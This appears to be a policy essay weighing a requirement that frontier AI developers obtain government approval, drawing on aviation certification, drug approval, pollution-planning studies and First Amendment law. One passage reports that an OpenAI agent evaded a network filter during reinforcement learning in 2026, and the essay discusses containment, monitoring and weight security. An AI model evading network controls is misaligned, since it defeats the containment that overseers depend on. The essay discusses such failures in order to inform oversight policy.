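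The design gives developers a reason to predict their models' abilities honestly. If a model scored outside the margin at a checkpoint, the developer would have to revise its forecasts, and the agency could demand more security. The board could also order a pause, for instance if a model already matched the best in the world a third of the way through training and still had much to gain. A developer that overestimated its model's ability would pay for safeguards it did not need, while one that underestimated it would risk a pause.

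While the model trained, the agency would draw up a list of requirements for release, called a certification basis, and the developer would propose tests to show that the model met each one. In aviation these requirements can be exact. A twin-engine airliner must be able to climb at a gradient of at least 1.2% once it is 400 feet above the take-off surface, and its emergency lights must last at least ten minutes. Unusual designs get extra requirements, and the Airbus A380 had 32. After the AI developer had run its tests and the agency had checked the results, the certificate would state how it could deploy the model.

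Salvador points to the FAA's safety record of only two deaths in American commercial aviation between 2010 and the proposal's publication in 2024. That figure excludes the 346 people killed when two Boeing 737 MAX aircraft, a model the FAA had certified, crashed in Indonesia in 2018 and Ethiopia in 2019. An experienced agency with decades of crash data can still approve an unsafe design, and an AI agency would start with far less knowledge.

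Drug approval is an even weaker comparison. A drug has a stated dose and purpose, so a trial can measure whether it helps patients. A general-purpose model has neither, and its users keep finding new uses for it. Daniel Carpenter, who has written a book on the FDA's power, and Carson Ezell examined the comparison in *An FDA for AI?* (2024). Salvador cites them on the difficulty of writing a complete list of requirements when the risks are new, and accepts that this is among the most troubling problems for the idea of requiring an approved plan.

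### The case against

Critics of approval can set out their argument in the same way:

1. Nobody agrees on how to test whether a frontier model is safe enough.
2. Regulators know less about the models than developers do.
3. Approval would favour established companies and delay benefits.
4. Rivals outside the law's reach would gain.
5. Developers would produce documents instead of safety.
6. Approved plans would soon be out of date.
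7. Requiring approval would therefore cost a great deal and prevent little.

The case against requiring an approved plan does not depend on every objection being right. If officials cannot judge a plan at all, for example, the requirement fails even if it costs nothing. But the objections about cost matter only to the extent that the costs outweigh the harm prevented.

### Judging safety without an agreed test

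Officials would struggle to write good requirements. *Certified Safe* asks for requirements that are specific, cover every serious danger, and come with tests that reliably show whether a model meets them. It acknowledges that these aims conflict, because a list of exact tests may miss a danger and still make a model appear safe. OpenAI's dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex depended on whether the model could work independently for long periods. The company had no definitive test for that, and a certifying agency would not have had one either.

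One reply is to standardise what developers measure. *Towards Enforceable Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (Ayobami, 2025) suggests defining each level of risk by observable tasks, such as fully automating the work of an entry-level researcher at an AI company. This would make it harder for two developers to classify similar models differently. It would also help decide when safeguards are due, but a list of a model's capabilities does not show whether the safeguards work.

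The better argument for requiring approval is that officials can reject bad evidence without having a perfect test. For example, they can see that a developer measured a model's hacking ability with its usual refusals switched on, or that the plan for protecting the weights ignores contractors. Requiring approval would let officials catch such errors, but not dangers that neither they nor the developer had thought of, and supporters should not promise otherwise.

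The gap in knowledge between governments and developers is wider in AI than in most industries. Hadfield observes that researchers and regulators can buy a car or a medical device, take it apart and test it. They cannot reproduce the training of a frontier model, and most of what they know about it is what the company chose to disclose. This is a weakness in a regulator, but it also supports requiring approval, because a company that wants permission has to hand over evidence that an agency able only to sue afterwards would have to find for itself.

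*From Principles to Rules* (Schuett, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) recommends that regulation start mainly with principles and move towards rules as knowledge improves. A principle might require only that models be safe and secure, while a rule might require developers to fine-tune them by a particular method. Rules are easier to enforce and make it clearer to developers what they must do, but they go out of date and encourage box-ticking. The paper also calls for regulators and outside experts to watch closely how developers apply the principles, and for urgent hiring of people who can do this.

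Schuett and colleagues base their recommendation on seven assumptions. The most important here is that regulators are better at judging a company's practices than at writing detailed rules. This is plausible, since reviewers can often find gaps in a safety argument they could not have written themselves, and British assessors of offshore safety cases worked largely in this way. The recommendation also assumes that frontier developers can tolerate uncertainty about what the law requires. They can do so more easily when they risk a later penalty than when they must wait for an official to decide what "safe and secure" means. An approval requirement based on principles would therefore need written reasons for each refusal and a quick appeal.

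Hadfield prefers to start with a much lighter condition. In 2023 she, Tino Cuéllar and Tim O'Reilly proposed that developers register their most advanced models with the government before deploying them in the country. The developer would disclose the model's size and training data, the safety tests it had run, and what it knew about the model's abilities and risks. Registration would not require passing any test, and the disclosures would stay confidential.

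Business customers would also face penalties for buying the services of an unregistered model, so officials could stop a model from being sold by suspending its registration. In the invented case, the developer could register the model, disclose that safeguard Y was missing, and release it on 2 March without needing prior approval. Officials would already have the relevant facts and could suspend the registration that day, but only if someone had read the file and was willing to act.

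### Established companies, delay and rivals abroad

OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told the US Senate in 2023 that his company supported licensing requirements. Such support from a leading company raises a reasonable suspicion that it wants to keep competitors out. Salvador accepts that approval could be prohibitively burdensome for small or new firms, which might need subsidies.

The threshold limits this problem. Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, estimates that only five to ten of the biggest companies would matter, each making one or two frontier training runs a year. A company that can spend hundreds of millions of dollars on a run can afford a compliance department. The rule would still favour developers that already knew the officials and had had models approved before, and a newcomer might wait longer because the agency trusted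 it less. However, OpenAI's more recent conduct does not fit the suspicion very well. The company opposed SB 1047 and now proposes a federal law modelled on state laws that have no approval condition.

The harm from delay is easy to overlook because nobody can name the patients whom an earlier release would have helped. Coglianese and Crum (2025), in *Leashes, not guardrails*, give the example of cancer screening, where AI can find tumours that even well-trained radiologists miss. A specialised screening tool would normally fall far below the threshold, but frontier models may speed up medical research more widely. FDA reviewers usually take six to ten months to decide on a new drug, and a delay that long could make a frontier model obsolete before anyone used it.

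*Certified Safe* proposes that officials and the developer agree on requirements during the months of training, which would save some time. A law would also have to specify what happens if officials miss their deadline. Under the American drug law of 1938, the FDA had only 60 days to reject a new drug, and Congress extended this to 180 days in 1962. An understaffed agency will let dangerous models through if a missed deadline counts as approval, and can block safe ones indefinitely if it counts as refusal. Refusal is the safer default for the small number of models that might cause irreparable harm, provided that a developer can ask a court to order a decision.

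The objection about rivals is weaker when the rivals are in the same country. A national law applies to every developer in the market, so a careful American company would no longer lose ground to a careless American one. Foreign companies that want American customers would also have to comply. Belfield suggests the stronger incentive of letting developers accumulate the most advanced chips only if they submit to oversight.

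Neither measure would stop a developer abroad that already had enough chips and did not need American customers. If such a company were about to release a dangerous model, holding back an American one would do little to protect the world. But approval would probably also require better security, and a thief who copies a model's weights gets most of the value of training it without paying to train it. A country that wants to stay ahead therefore has its own reason to require a secure data centre before a training run begins. The security requirement may help a national lead more than it harms it.

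### Stale plans and paper plans

AI changes quickly enough to make almost any fixed rule outdated. Salvador cites a comparison in which the best model of 2021 had 280 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a model, and was outperformed by late 2023 by a model with 7 billion. Salvador also warns that progress may bring so many models over a fixed computing threshold that officials could not keep up with the applications. A developer can also learn something that makes a plan it favored two months earlier look misguided.

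Coglianese and Crum think that talking about "guardrails" for AI encourages this mistake. Guardrails are built along a known road, but nobody knows in advance how AI will develop. For example, a lawmaker might try to prevent discrimination by forbidding developers to use race as a variable. A model can still learn to discriminate from postal codes, and the ban might keep developers from checking for it. Coglianese and Crum prefer a "leash", their name for management-based regulation, which lets a company change its methods as it learns.

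Coglianese and Crum's argument counts against fixed technical standards, but it is compatible with requiring approval. Officials could approve a developer's plan for finding and managing risks while leaving it free to improve its tools. The developer would need new permission only for changes that weakened protection. Coglianese and Crum stress that flexible regulation, which they compare to a leash, protects people only while someone keeps overseeing it, and a developer under commercial pressure may not always be the right overseer.

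Required planning can also become mere paperwork, as the American oil spill plans showed, but the evidence from pollution control is more encouraging. Fourteen American states adopted laws that made factories review how they used toxic chemicals and set their own goals and procedures for reducing the risk. *Are management-based regulations effective?* (Bennear, 2007) used the differences between states as a natural experiment to evaluate these laws. *The Impact of Quasi-Regulatory Mechanisms on Polluting Behavior* used a similar method, relating toxic releases from individual facilities to when each state adopted its programme and what the programme contained. It found strong evidence that pollution prevention programmes can affect releases, and a significant effect from the federal Pollution Prevention Act of 1990.

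This research gives good reason to doubt that required plans are always just paperwork. But it only partly supports AI safety plans, because a factory can measure the chemicals it releases each year to see whether its plan is working, and may save money by wasting less, while a developer cannot count the catastrophes it has avoided. The research also examines the effect of planning, so it cannot show what would have happened if factories had needed an official's permission before operating.

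A required document can be worse than useless if a company falsifies the evidence behind it. Salvador lists fraudulent test results among the main enforcement problems. Officials can reduce the risk by watching important tests or repeating a few chosen at random, which costs much less than repeating them all. The law would need to give them the right to do this and protect employees who report fraud.

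### Where the gate should stand

An approval requirement that applies only at release does not prevent harm during testing, as the attack on Hugging Face showed. It would also leave a finished model's weights open to theft while the developer prepared its application.

Belfield's proposal starts with training. Companies would first notify the government of a planned frontier training run, then submit a safety case for it, as operators do for nuclear power plants. In time they might need approval, as scientists do for some high-risk biological experiments and companies do for rocket launches. Regulators would review the model's release separately and could demand more tests, stronger safeguards or further training, so a developer would have to make one argument for training a model and a different one later for releasing it.

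A safety case for training has to show that the run will be safe, not that the finished model will be harmless. This answers much of the objection that nobody can assess a model before it exists, because the safety of the run depends on things officials can inspect beforehand. They can check whether the training environment is cut off from the internet, who watches the agents, how quickly staff can stop them, and whether the weights are secure. According to the complaint against OpenAI, weaknesses of this kind led to the attack.

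It is hard to decide when a developer should need an approved plan. Reinforcement learning, sometimes with access to tools, comes after pre-training, and OpenAI's agent was in this later training when it evaded a network filter in September 2026. A review held only at the start of pre-training would have come months too early to examine the environment that failed. A sensible law would require general security before pre-training and evidence of containment before a highly capable model first acts on a computer with tools, even in a test.

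*Certified Safe* covers both stages with one authorisation and continued monitoring, an approach that would also work if officials inspected the later environments. The proposal accepts that a first law might require approval only before release, and add required approval before training later, when models become more attractive to thieves. That order made sense in 2024, but after the break-ins of 2026 it would address the most clearly demonstrated danger last.

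Internal use is the easiest stage to hide, because a developer could use an unapproved model for its own research without any customer noticing. Belfield describes a partial check for secret training, in which an auditor sends cryptographic puzzles to randomly chosen chips in a large data centre. If a chip does not return a solution in time, it may be busy with an undeclared training run. The auditor learns only whether the chip is in use, which protects the company's secrets. It would be much harder to tell approved from unapproved use of a finished model with this method, so officials would depend more on employees willing to report it.

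### Whether licensing a model restrains speech

In the United States, a developer could argue that an approval condition violates the First Amendment's protection of free speech. Courts are especially suspicious of prior restraints, meaning rules that forbid speech until an official approves it. If publishing a model counts as speech, requiring a licence to publish one looks like a prior restraint.

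The closest precedent is a 1990s case about encryption. Daniel Bernstein wanted to publish an encryption program called Snuffle, but the government treated such software as a munition and required a licence. A federal trial court agreed with him that the source code was speech. According to *Governing AI R&D* (Mark and Scher, 2025), the appeal court did not extend free-speech protection to object code, the version that a computer runs, because it instructs a machine and does not communicate with people. The case never reached the Supreme Court and does not bind other courts.

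Mark and Scher conclude that the First Amendment probably protects the algorithms behind a model but not its weights. The distinction is sensible, because a researcher can learn from reading an algorithm, while the weights are billions of numbers that mean almost nothing to a reader. An open-weight developer would reply that researchers study the weights to understand how models work, and a judge might find that persuasive.

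Even if a court treated release as speech, Mark and Scher expect an approval requirement to survive because the law could give developers enough procedural protection. In *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965), a case about film censorship, the Supreme Court required the censor to decide quickly, go to court to uphold a ban, and carry the burden of proof. An AI law that met the same conditions would lose much of its purpose, because the burden of proof would move from the developer to the government. A court might well apply a looser standard to rules that did not depend on what a model said. Mark and Scher favour requiring approval, and a developer's lawyers would surely be less confident that it is constitutional.

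Legislators can lower the risk by limiting what officials judge. A requirement that a model resist theft, or be unable to attack a power grid without human help, has little to do with anyone's opinions. *Certified Safe* would also have the agency set requirements on bias and misinformation, which comes much closer to regulating speech. An agency confined to catastrophic risk would have a better chance in court and would be less useful to a president who wanted to punish a company for its politics. The objection is also weaker when approval is required before training, since a company that must secure its data centre is still free to publish.

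A ban on publishing dangerous AI research would be much harder to defend in court. Mark and Scher compare it with the Atomic Energy Act, which made some nuclear research secret, but they think a court would treat the ban as a classic prior restraint. The government would have to show a direct, immediate and irreparable threat to public safety.

Limits on administrative agencies may be a harder legal problem than speech, and Mark and Scher think they are the largest obstacle to requiring approval. Courts expect clear authority from Congress before an agency makes a decision of great economic and political importance, so no existing agency could safely base a licensing system on an old statute. Ordinary federal rulemaking is also slow compared with AI development. Congress could help by setting the main duties itself and letting the agency update technical tests under a faster procedure.

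### Whether voluntary rules lead to law or delay it

Soft law is lawyers' term for standards and commitments that courts cannot enforce. There is a great deal of it on AI, including 84 statements of principle by 2019, according to Hadfield. In 2021 Carlos Gutierrez and Gary Marchant predicted that soft law would be the dominant form of AI governance "for the foreseeable future" (quoted in Hadfield and Clark's *Regulatory Markets*, 2023). The release of ChatGPT in late 2022 made governments more anxious to regulate, and the prediction now looks wrong for Europe and only partly right for the United States.

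Voluntary rules can prepare the way for binding ones by giving legislators a text that companies have already tried. SB 53 turned existing company practice into a legal duty before any AI catastrophe had happened. Banking followed a similar path after a crisis. Ayobami recounts that American banks once designed their own stress tests, which estimate how a bank would cope with a recession. After the crash of 2008, Congress passed a law under which the Federal Reserve set common scenarios, while banks could still use their own models to calculate the results.

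Soft law can also remove the pressure for binding rules. The American offshore safety code remained voluntary for about seventeen years, and companies cited it as an argument against a mandatory one. No one can know whether Congress or the regulator would have acted sooner without it. Legislators may not have wanted a rule until the Deepwater Horizon exploded, in which case the voluntary code was better than nothing.

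Voluntary frameworks may also limit what binding ones require. Companies accept a law most easily when it requires what they already do, so legislators are tempted to copy current practice and go no further. Hadfield and Clark observe that nearly all Western AI regulation, voluntary or compulsory, relies on firms to assess their own risks and plan how to manage them. Making such plans compulsory changes who can enforce them but does not give any official the power to reject them. Requiring approval as well takes a separate political decision, and experience with soft law gives little reason to expect that decision to follow automatically.

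Governments also do not always move towards stronger rules. The Biden administration obtained voluntary safety commitments from AI companies in July 2023 and within months issued an executive order requiring developers of very large models to report to the government. The next administration rescinded the order, and in September 2026 the White House was again collecting signatures on a voluntary accord.
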